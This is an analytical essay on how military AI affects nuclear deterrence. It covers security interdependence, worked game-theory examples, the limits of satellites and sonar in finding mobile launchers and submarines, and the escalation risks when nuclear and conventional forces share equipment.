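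An arms race is one possible result of security interdependence. The owner of the 20 trucks might build 50 more, which would probably prompt its rival to build more missiles. If the owner instead dug tunnels for its existing trucks, the two sides' security would be just as closely connected, but there would be no race in missile numbers.

Barry Buzan and colleagues in the Copenhagen School of security studies developed the idea of a regional security complex, a group of neighbouring states whose security problems are linked, mainly by proximity but also by how the states perceive one another. TRENDS Research & Advisory applies the theory to AI, which it describes as spreading from cyberspace and tying the other domains together. In one of its scenarios, armed groups allied with Iran corrupt the data behind American logistics software, which then sends supplies along exposed routes. The groups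 are local, but the software and satellites they interfere with may serve forces worldwide. Links through space and cyberspace can therefore connect states in different regions.

Cross-domain deterrence is a policy, unlike security interdependence, which is a condition. Lindsay and Gartzke define cross-domain deterrence as the use of threats of one type to discourage behaviour of another type, such as threatening to answer a cyberattack with sanctions or air strikes. The practice is ancient. Sparta tried to deter Athens with its army, while Athens relied on its navy.

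Success in one domain can move the contest to another. In 1940 the Royal Navy stood in the way of a German invasion, so Germany tried to defeat the Royal Air Force first, and later turned to submarines. Lindsay and Gartzke call this designing around a deterrent.

Threats across domains are also harder to interpret. A 2010 Pentagon working group worried that rivals lacked common norms for judging whether an unfamiliar move was proportionate, so one side's attempt to calm a crisis might provoke the other to strike first. Secrecy makes this worse. A government can parade its tanks, but if it reveals a flaw it has found in an enemy's network, the enemy can fix it. *Politics by many other means* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2020) argues that forces in different domains are good for different things, and that a state cannot get the most credible threats, the most effective forces and the lowest costs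 at once. Military AI that works best when it is secret may help win a war but do little to deter one.

### An illustrative example with two states

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a cross-domain link can undermine restraint. States A and B each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to deploy an AI system that could help find the other's missile launchers. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

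| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A deploys | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, and each does worst if it holds back while the other deploys. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. If A holds back, it can expect 4*p*. If it deploys, it can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two-thirds.

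Now suppose A connects its nuclear forces to a satellite network that B's system could also disrupt. If B alone deploys, A could lose its communications as well as its launchers, and A's payoff falls from 0 to −4. Holding back is now worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4. This is more than 2 + *p* only if *p* is above six-sevenths, or about 86%.

If A thinks B is 75% likely to hold back, the link changes A's choice from holding back to deploying, even though B has not become more hostile and A still likes mutual restraint best. But if B understands A's position, B will expect A to deploy and will do the same. Both then get a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

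The odds that the other side will hold back must be greater than the gap between a state's payoff when both deploy and its payoff when it alone is exposed. The gap is 2 without the link and 6 with it, so the odds must be better than 2 to 1 and 6 to 1, respectively. Protection lowers the required odds. If A had a spare communications network that raised its worst payoff to 1, even odds would be enough. Jervis describes American analysts who argued around 1960, on similar grounds, that the United States would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

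Governments sometimes reason this way, though without payoff tables. Jervis quotes a 1903 British memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It described what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. It concluded that Britain should build.

The example leaves out the fact that states usually deal with each other repeatedly. Jervis argues that a series of small steps is safer than one large decision because each side can check what the other has done before it risks more. Software makes these checks difficult, which is also a problem for verification.

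### Three or more states

With three states, a system aimed at one can weaken another. Suppose A deploys satellites and software to find B's mobile launchers. C has launchers too, and the satellites also pass over its territory. With some new training images, the software could recognise C's launchers as well as B's. C responds to A by building more missiles, so B, which borders C, now faces a larger arsenal.

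C also has more governments to trust. If a deployment by either A or B would leave C exposed, and C's payoffs are the same as in the two-state example, C should hold back only if there is more than a two-thirds chance that both of the others will. If A and B decide independently and are equally likely to hold back, each must be about 82% likely to do so, because 0.82 × 0.82 is about 0.67. If C's worst payoff is −4, each must be about 93% likely to hold back.

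Three states cannot each have as many weapons as the other two combined. If A has as many as B and C together, and B has as many as A and C together, C must have none. Jervis thought the security dilemma could not be solved when every state fears that many others would join an attack on it. Winston Churchill saw Britain's position this way. He wrote of small countries buying warships, "It is sport to them. It is death to us," because those ships might one day join Britain's enemies.

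Nuclear weapons partly ease the security dilemma, since a state needs enough surviving weapons to retaliate and does not have to match everyone else's. They ease it less for a state that also wants to be able to destroy its enemies' nuclear forces, a strategy called counterforce, because a second enemy adds more targets. An Atlantic Council paper on the rivalry between the United States, Russia and China concludes that the United States will need significantly more nuclear weapons as long as it keeps its current missions and planning principles. The paper recommends moving away from a doctrine based only on counterforce.

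A and B could not settle their rivalry alone, because B would still have to worry about the missiles that C built in response to A. C's response depends on what it believes the satellites are for, whatever A intended. *Entangled Deterrence*, a paper from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, also stresses perception. It describes China's nuclear forces as expanding rapidly, conventional and nuclear operations as increasingly entangled, and adversaries' beliefs as a growing influence on deterrence and crisis stability.

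### Aggressive states

The security dilemma describes states that would be content if they felt safe, and critics reply that some states want more than safety. A 2026 China-US Focus commentary makes this point about the United States and China. It warns that they could "win the race but lose security", but denies that this is simply a security dilemma, because neither side merely wants to preserve the status quo.

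In the two-state example, an aggressive government might value deploying alone at 5 instead of 3. It would then deploy regardless of what it expected the other side to do, and no reassurance could change its mind. The other side would have to deploy too, or accept the worst outcome. Calls for more arms rest on roughly this reasoning. The Atlantic Council, for instance, wants stronger American and NATO conventional forces, nuclear forces and missile defences, and expects no binding arms control among the major powers for the foreseeable future.

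Jervis took the objection seriously. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to think that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began. They were careful to avoid an unnecessary conflict with a Germany they mistakenly thought was frightened. Motives can also be mixed. Jervis thinks it partly misleading to ask whether Germany went to war in 1914 to expand or to protect its position, because leaders who believed in the power of attack saw war as the best way to do both.

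The objection limits what reassurance can achieve, but the two sides' security remains connected. The objection also makes the opacity of software more worrying, because an aggressive government and a frightened one might both want a system that finds launchers, and their rivals would have little chance of telling from the software which kind of government they faced.

### Links that restrain

Some links may make both sides more cautious. According to the summary of a 2018 Livermore workshop, cited by Roberts, anyone who understands military operations in space and cyberspace will expect significant retaliation for a first strike there. Such a strike may also do little to protect the attacker's own satellites and networks. Lindsay and Gartzke describe China's 2007 anti-satellite weapon test, which left a large cloud of debris in low orbit that could hit anyone's satellites.

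In the two-state example, shared losses restrain both sides only if neither would be much worse off holding back alone than if both deployed. Suppose the payoff when both deploy falls from 2 to −4, because each side would disrupt networks that the other needs. If a state that holds back alone also gets −4, there is no gap between the two payoffs, and holding back is the better choice if there is any chance that the other side will do the same. But if a state that holds back alone gets −10, the gap is 6 again, and the other side must be as likely to hold back as before for restraint to be the better choice.

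Some countries have depended on satellites more than others. Lindsay and Gartzke wrote in 2016 that losing important satellites could endanger America's ability to project power abroad, and that China saw cyberattacks as a cheap, long-range way to counter that power. A country that fights close to home can rely more on cables and ground radar. China's own plans for kill webs could reduce the difference by giving Beijing more satellites and networks to lose.

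Even equal dependence can create risks. Jervis warns that when a breakdown would be the worst outcome for both sides, each may be tempted to threaten one in the hope that the other will back down. The 2018 workshop summary that describes mutual vulnerability as a source of caution also predicts that competition across many domains will have a "corrosive impact" on crisis stability. Fear of disruption also restrains attacks more than deployments. For example, two governments could refrain from attacking each other's satellites for years while both continued training software to find each other's launchers.

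## Whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces

Software that finds launchers matters most if it could help one state disarm another. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that technology was making this more feasible. States protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, as in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argued that accurate missiles had made silos much less safe, and that better sensors and computing were making weapons harder to hide.

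The fear has a precedent. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, and a secret 1983 study indicated, under generous assumptions, that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

A disarming attack today would also have to destroy missiles carried on trucks. The attacker must find the launchers, recognise them, and hit them before they move or fire. AI helps most with recognition, but finding and hitting the launchers depend on satellite orbits, weather, missile flight times and the number of targets.

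### Watching launchers from space

Satellites have become much cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s with the SkySats of the American company Planet. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million to build and had a resolution of 10 metres. Two of them could photograph a target once a day. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. The 21 SkySats in orbit could revisit a target six times a day on average, and Planet planned to increase that to 30. Launch prices have also fallen, from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

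Cameras still need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30% of the time on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellite cameras could have seen all four at once for only 64 hours that year. They conclude that even continuous camera coverage should not pose a significant threat to nuclear forces.

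Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects along its path to produce an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. Another type of radar detects moving vehicles by the Doppler shift, a small change in the frequency of their echoes. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger shift, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 detected cars travelling at 8 km/h.

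Cost used to be the main obstacle. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising the average to 75% would have taken 88 satellites. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Radars this small survey about a hundredth as much ground as the large ones. If coverage grows in proportion to the number of satellites, 2,100 small ones would match the 21 large ones, for $10.5 billion to $21 billion. Matching the 88 would take 8,800 and cost $44 billion to $88 billion, before launch and operating costs.

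Those numbers are no longer implausible. SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites in orbit by April 2024. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) reports that the United States is pursuing a constellation of radar satellites and will launch the first in 2028. Near-continuous radar coverage of a large country is still expensive, but it is no longer unaffordable.

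### Decoys and disguises

Software then has to pick out the launchers in the images. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 200,000 lorries of similar size, and a detection model catches 99% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the lorries. The model flags 99 launchers and about 2,000 lorries, so about one alarm in 21 is real. Checking each flagged vehicle with another sensor would remove most false alarms, but only if the two sensors make different mistakes.

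A good disguise can fool both. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried in a vehicle that looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran think it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite images.

An attacker could avoid the recognition problem by following each vehicle from the moment it left a known garrison. But after one gap in coverage, perhaps in a tunnel or a busy depot, the attacker would again have to pick out the launcher from other traffic.

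Several satellites can also locate launchers and command posts by triangulating their radio signals. Crews can respond by using landlines, lasers or very short transmissions. Generative AI could also produce fake radio traffic that is hard to distinguish from real traffic, and Fetter and Sankaran expect that hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would be fairly simple and cheap.

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND Corporation researcher Edward Geist argues that AI can help the deceiver as well as the searcher, so it may increase uncertainty in war instead of reducing it. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions.

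The defender has an advantage because it can save its best deception methods for wartime. The attacker trains its software on what it sees in peacetime, when launchers may exercise without their full set of decoys and jammers. The attacker might learn from its mistakes in a long conventional war, but it would probably not have time before a nuclear strike.

However, deception has to be thorough, because a disguised launcher still needs a crew, guards and fuel. If it always travels with the same three escort vehicles, a model could learn to detect the convoy.

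### Hitting a launcher that moves

The number of warheads an attacker needs depends on how far a launcher could have driven since it was last seen. In an invented example, a launcher drives at 30 km/h and one warhead destroys any launcher within about 3 kilometres, an area of 28 square kilometres. After 10 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres, so the attacker needs about three warheads. After an hour, the circle covers about 2,800 square kilometres, and the attacker needs about 100.

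| Time since last sighting | Greatest distance driven | Area to cover | Warheads if the launcher can drive anywhere | Warheads if it must stay on one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | about 3 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | about 11 | 4 |
| 40 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | about 45 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 km² | about 100 | 10 |

The figures for open country are slightly too low, because circles cannot cover an area without overlapping.

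Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, which gives mobile launchers time to move. Fetter and Sankaran, citing earlier work by Fetter and the political scientist Charles Glaser, estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for each launcher that can use several roads or drive off them. At 45 warheads per launcher, destroying 100 launchers would take 4,500 warheads, nearly three times the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side. These figures are a good reason to expect large arsenals to remain survivable, as Glaser and others do.

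Even if satellites track a mobile launcher continuously, the missile aimed at it has to receive the launcher's new position in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the updates or even divert a warhead. The warheads on today's ballistic missiles also cannot change course after they separate, about 10 minutes after launch. An attacker would therefore need new long-range missiles as well as new satellites.

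It could also shorten the flight. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, which brings the example back to about three warheads per launcher. But the submarine has to be close to the coast, and launchers deep inside Russia or China may be out of range. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that hypersonic glide weapons would arrive only 3 to 6 minutes before an ordinary ballistic missile, and after one on a low trajectory.

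All this assumes that the launchers are moving. Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, according to Pimpale, so most would be at known locations in a surprise attack. Satellites might then be most useful in the first hours of a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker who sees crews preparing to leave a base may feel pressure to strike before they go. Software that monitored garrison gates for unusual activity could create that pressure even if it never tracked a launcher on the road.

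### Why near-success is not enough

Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 launchers in a force of that size is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 100 launchers, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and on average five survive. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

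Missile defence could make up for some of the failures. Pimpale puts the number of US interceptors at 44 and each one's chance of success at 55%. If five missiles with one warhead each survived, the defender could fire eight interceptors at every warhead and would have about a 99% chance of stopping them all. If each missile carried four warheads, the defender could fire only two interceptors at each warhead, and the chance of stopping all 20 would fall to about 1%. Decoys would lower that chance further.

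The assumption of independence is doubtful when the same satellites and software find all the targets. In the extreme case, the system has a 95% chance of working perfectly and a 5% chance of failing completely, which would leave every launcher intact. Each launcher still has a 95% chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives is also 95%, whether there are 20 launchers or 100.

Correlation therefore weakens the protection a large arsenal gives. A reckless attacker might be tempted by a 95% chance of complete success, where independent shots offered almost none. A cautious attacker would notice that a single undetected trick, such as a new type of decoy, could leave it facing the entire enemy arsenal. It would also have trouble confirming the 95% figure, because nobody can rehearse a disarming attack against a rival's real forces, and even a hundred successful tests are weak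 evidence if they all share a wrong assumption.

### Why submarines are harder to find

Radar can detect a launcher because it is a large metal object on the earth's surface, but seawater hides a submarine from almost every sensor except sonar. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI, the technologies that people most often expect to change this. Sanchez found that only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection, and called the gains evolutionary, not revolutionary. On this view, a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

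Radar satellites look for the waves that a moving submarine raises on the surface. A shallow, fast submarine makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a satellite might detect in its highest-resolution mode. That mode covers a small area, so the operator must already know where to look. When the satellite scans a wide area, its resolution is about ten times worse. By Fetter and Sankaran's calculation, a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, so software analysing the radar data would have no signal to find.

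Lasers can detect a stationary submarine. Pimpale says that certain frequencies reach about 200 metres down in clear weather, within the depths where nuclear submarines usually operate. But water absorbs light quickly. If water halves the strength of a pulse every 15 metres, a pulse that travels to a submarine at 100 metres and back returns with about a ten-thousandth of its strength, before any losses from scattering. At 200 metres, it returns with about a hundred-millionth, so doubling the depth from 100 metres would take a laser about 10,000 times more powerful.

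Magnetic sensors, including quantum ones, detect the slight disturbance a submarine's steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive has only ten times the range. The more sensitive sensor also picks up more natural magnetic noise.

Sound travels much farther under water than light does. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. Stefanick writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that navies have come to rely more on active sonar as submarines have become quieter, though hull coatings absorb some of the pulse. The pulse also warns the submarine that somebody is searching. Passive sonar only listens, so it gives no warning.

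### What AI adds to passive sonar

Passive sonar records many sounds, including those of ships' engines and whales. Software has to pick out the faint, regular sounds of a submarine's machinery from this noise. A trained model might recognise patterns too weak or irregular for older programs to detect, and it can run continuously without the fatigue that affects human operators.

A rough calculation shows why such gains may not amount to a revolution. Suppose an underwater microphone can hear a certain submarine 10 kilometres away, and so covers about 314 square kilometres. Covering 30 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 95,000 microphones. Now suppose AI can recognise sounds half as strong. If sound weakens with the square of the distance, the range rises to about 14 kilometres and the number of microphones needed falls to about 48,000. That is a large reduction, but the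 network would still be huge, and a submarine half as loud would cancel the gain.

Stefanick sees the trade-off between detections and false alarms as a fundamental limit for sonar as well as satellite images. Sound also bends and fluctuates as it passes through the sea. The ranges at which passive sonar detects submarines appear to be shrinking, despite better sonar and signal processing. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they occasionally collide with each other.

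Climate change may further shrink sonar detection ranges in parts of the North Atlantic and the western Pacific. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* summarises modelling by NATO scientists in which warmer surface water bends sound down into cooler layers, which could reduce those ranges sharply.

Geography is the best reason to doubt that Sanchez's conclusion holds as a general rule. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Stefanick explains that Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect and leave from ports close to American allies, so they stay mostly in bastions, which are seas near home that their own ships, aircraft and mines can defend. Covering a bastion of one million square kilometres would take only about 3,200 of the microphones in the example, but the American navy would have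 to install and maintain them where the defender could attack it.

Stefanick thinks this favours the submarines, because the same sensors and drones are easier to use near one's own coast than off someone else's. American attack submarines remain the most potent threat to the bastions, but their number fell from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 at the end of fiscal 2022.

All these arguments apply to submarines at sea. Stefanick assumes that satellites can detect those in port or on the surface. A country that keeps only one missile submarine on patrol could therefore lose its whole sea-based deterrent if a rival found that boat.

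### Underwater drones and a transparent ocean

An attacker must keep tracking a submarine after finding it, because it will have moved by the time a weapon arrives. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily and expects underwater drones to follow the submarines after that.

Horowitz doubts that drones can find submarines well. They would have to stay at sea for a long time and be quiet enough to avoid detection, but they have little room for batteries or sensors. Even monitoring the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

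Underwater drones would also have trouble reporting what they found. In O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026), Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution described "basic problems of physics" that limit communication with a distant underwater drone. Sound travels about 1.5 kilometres a second in water, so a message takes more than three minutes to travel 300 kilometres, and other submarines may hear it. A drone that surfaces to use radio may lose the submarine it is following. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) similarly judged that physics "for now" keeps the seas far from transparent.

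AI can partly overcome this difficulty, because a drone that makes its own decisions needs fewer orders. But the drone still has to report the submarine's position before anyone can attack, unless the drone itself is armed and has permission to attack.

The American programmes have also been slow. O'Connor reports that Boeing's Orca, a very large underwater drone, is about five years late, and that Northrop Grumman's Manta Ray, designed for the Pentagon's research agency, should be ready for operations in about a decade.

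Some specialists are much less confident that submarines will stay hidden. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, expects networks of intelligent machines to leave even the quietest submarine with fewer places to hide, and thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. *Transparent Oceans?*, by an Australian National University panel, considered broad areas of science up to the 2050s. According to *See-through seas*, the panel concluded in 2020 that the oceans were "at least likely" to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances.

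The Australian forecast is harder to dismiss than the British one. A system that will make the oceans transparent within ten years, as the British forecast predicts, should already exist as a working prototype, but the published evidence points to long delays and short detection ranges. The Australian forecast is for the 2050s, which leaves time for discoveries that nobody can assess today. That period also overlaps with the service lives of submarines now under construction.

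China has the most ambitious public plan. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a network with five layers, from the seabed to space. In an exercise in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared data on the sea, ships and aircraft in real time. Horowitz (2026), testifying to a US congressional commission, described China's wider undersea expansion as an attempt to undermine American superiority. Some Chinese articles claim that such a system could cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5%, though this is better evidence of ambition than of performance. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the British think tank RUSI, cited in Asia Times, note that such a reduction would require several layers of connected sensors. It would presumably also require a lot of data on how each target sounds.

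### If AI speeds up the research

Judgements about "the coming decades" usually assume that research will proceed at roughly its usual pace. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

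This thought experiment exposes an ambiguity that weakens Sanchez's conclusion. If "decades" means the time needed for a certain amount of research, AI could shorten it, but if it means the time sensors need to overcome the absorption of light in seawater, more research may never be enough.

Pimpale argues that a disarming attack has always been possible in principle but too expensive, and that this could change by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could by then cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten, while its rival's costs stayed the same. A defender facing $1 million missiles loses the spending race if each interceptor costs $10 million, but wins it if each costs $100,000. With lower costs, the leading country could afford radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space, all at once.

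Pimpale's figures make a tenfold cost reduction look hard to achieve. At two American launch companies, research and development accounted for 28% to 48% of spending, and administration for 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% went on making and operating the products. If AI made all the research and administration free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale replies that production also includes a lot of office work, and that suppliers' prices would fall for the same reasons. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. A tenfold reduction therefore requires savings throughout the supply chain, including in testing.

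Time savings have a similar limit, which engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose analysis and design take 70% of a project's time, and building and testing take the rest. If AI does the analysis and design ten times faster, the project takes 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of the original time, so it is 2.7 times faster. Even if AI did the analysis and design instantly, the project would be only 3.3 times faster. Pimpale acknowledges that research would eventually have to wait for experiments.

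Submarine detection probably depends on experiments more than most fields do. AI systems have already made discoveries in mathematics and physics, but a new mathematical proof does not require trials at sea. To show that a sensor can find submarines, a navy has to test it in different seas and seasons, and it cannot arrange trials with a rival's quiet submarines. Simulations may reduce the number of trials, but they are least reliable for signals that nobody has yet measured.

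The argument that a lead in AI could expose hidden nuclear forces is stronger for launchers on land. Radar can already detect a truck. The remaining obstacles are the number of satellites, the quality of recognition and the design of missiles, and cheaper engineering helps with all three. Pimpale accepts that the defender could dig tunnels and build decoys fairly quickly, but the side with better AI could also find ways round them faster. Pimpale estimates that this side would need two to five years to turn its lead into the ability to disarm its rival.

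During those years, the rival would still have its weapons. The leader would have to succeed in every part of the plan at once, including preventing launch on warning, without an earlier attack to learn from. If it had an 80% chance of succeeding in each of five independent parts, its chance of succeeding in all of them would be about 33%. The leader could overcome those odds only if its AI lead were large and lasted for years, and if the rival did not notice the thousands of new satellites overhead.

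### Losing confidence before losing weapons

Governments may react to a sensor's potential long before anyone can show that it works. Horowitz expects states that doubt their ability to retaliate to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces than states that trust it. Pimpale thinks that merely believing a breakthrough is coming would lead states to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning.

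The same technical facts can also frighten both sides. In the earlier example, the owner of 20 mobile missiles wanted at least five to survive. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each missile, the chance that five or more survive is only about 0.3%, so the owner has reason to worry. But there is also a 64% chance that at least one survives, and that missile could destroy one of the attacker's cities. With 100 missiles, the owner has about a 56% chance of keeping at least five, and the attacker is almost certain to face retaliation.

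Secrecy widens the difference because the owner may assume the worst about the attacker's software, and the attacker may do the same about the owner's decoys. Caution on both sides makes a deliberate disarming attack less likely, but the owner may still raise its alert level or, like China, build more launchers. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable state should be able to counter persistent surveillance with camouflage, concealment and deception. They are less sure that governments will consider these measures enough without adding weapons.

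Submarines should reassure their owners more than launchers do. The most recent American nuclear policy review, quoted in *See-through seas*, found no known, credible near-term threat to the country's missile submarines. A navy can gather some evidence for such a finding by testing its submarines against its own best sensors, but it can't test them as well against a rival's secret sensors. China and Russia have more reason to doubt their test results, because their submarines operate in smaller seas and have faced American trackers before.

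## Nuclear and conventional forces that share satellites, networks and weapons

An attacker can endanger a rival's nuclear forces without looking for them if those forces share equipment with conventional ones, an arrangement called entanglement. Suppose the rival uses one satellite both to warn of nuclear attack and to help shoot down conventional missiles. Disabling that satellite to win a conventional battle would also weaken the nuclear warning system. *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018) calls such an attack "incidental" because the harm to nuclear operations is a by-product. But the victim cannot see the attacker's reasons, and the same damage would help prepare for a nuclear strike.

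### What the forces share

The United States acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars can warn of a nuclear strike and also trigger defences against conventional ballistic missiles, according to *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018). Russia also uses its warning radars to track objects in space, which could help it attack American satellites. In a conventional war, the United States would therefore have a reason to bomb a radar that Russia needs for nuclear warning.

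New conventional weapons can give a nuclear warning system a conventional role as well. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives the example of hypersonic gliders. Ground radars would mostly miss them, so satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. If the United States fields conventional gliders, Russian satellites that may have been used only for nuclear warning will also help defend against conventional attack, and Washington will have a new reason to disable them.

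Longer-range ballistic missiles have a similar effect on radars. In 2019, only one American early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to be of much use against conventional missiles. *China’s DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* (Erickson, 2025) presents the DF-27 as a conventional missile that can reach the American homeland. Such a missile could make other American early-warning radars useful against conventional attack too.

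Command networks are harder to map. According to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Official descriptions also leave out a "staggering number" of other networks, sensors and platforms that feed into the nuclear system or could connect to it. For example, a surveillance aircraft on an ordinary patrol might supply information that ends up in a nuclear briefing. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, but considered its use in neighbouring systems almost certain, in which case leaders might rely on AI without knowing it.

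*On the Radar*, a CSIS study, attributes much of this sharing to convenience, lower costs and flexibility. Acton writes that budget cuts after the Cold War left American nuclear command with fewer spare systems, so the loss of any one shared satellite matters more.

### How a conventional attack could turn nuclear

Acton describes three mechanisms, which differ in what the victim fears.

In crisis instability, the victim of an attack fears for its own nuclear weapons. If the United States bombed a Russian warning radar to protect American satellites, Moscow might think an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. Acton and colleagues expect Russia to disperse its mobile missiles, put bombers on alert or issue threats before firing anything. But if Russia lost its warning satellites, it might begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles so it could fire them at very short notice.

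A government that is confident it can retaliate can still misinterpret a warning. Suppose American defences in Europe are shooting down Russian conventional missiles, and Russia attacks the American warning system to get more of them through. Washington also relies on that system to defend American territory against a small nuclear strike, so it might conclude that Russia is about to launch one.

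The third mechanism is the closing of what Acton calls the damage-limitation window. American strategy aims to reduce the harm of a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting some of the rest. This depends on satellites and other sensors that can locate mobile missiles. If China began to disable these sensors during a conventional war, Washington might fear that it had to act soon or lose the ability to limit damage. Better software for finding launchers could add to this pressure, because a country that can find them loses more when its satellites are disabled.

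Acton thinks nuclear use is possible in each case but lesser steps are more likely. For example, Washington might threaten nuclear use or launch conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia. Those strikes could widen a war that both sides had tried to limit.

No war between major nuclear powers has tested these mechanisms. The nearest case is Ukraine's attack on two Russian early-warning radar sites in May 2024. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that drones damaged at least one radar at Armavir, near the Black Sea, and also attacked the site at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. A Ukrainian intelligence source said the radars monitored Ukrainian forces. Acton (2024), in a commentary against giving Ukraine more freedom to fire American weapons into Russia, agreed that Armavir could probably detect some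 missiles fired at Crimea, but thought that attacking it had only a modest military benefit and that attacking Orsk had none.

Acton worried mainly that Moscow might believe Washington had ordered the attacks to prepare for a nuclear war. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator, speculated publicly that the United States had known about the attacks or even directed them. A deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical response", but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The episode suggests that such attacks need not lead to nuclear war. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the attacker had its own nuclear weapons, or if the victim had no other radars to rely on.

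### Missiles that can carry either warhead

Early ballistic missiles were too inaccurate to do much damage with conventional explosives. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) cites an American estimate that one Soviet missile of the 1950s had an accuracy of about 900 metres, which gave it roughly a 5% chance of directly hitting a building the size of the Pentagon. Longer-range missiles were even less accurate and carried only nuclear warheads, so anyone who identified one knew how it was armed.

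Better guidance has removed a clue to whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China's intermediate-range DF-26 can carry either, and so can Russia's shorter-range Iskander-M. NATO has trouble judging which warheads Russia has available for such missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic.

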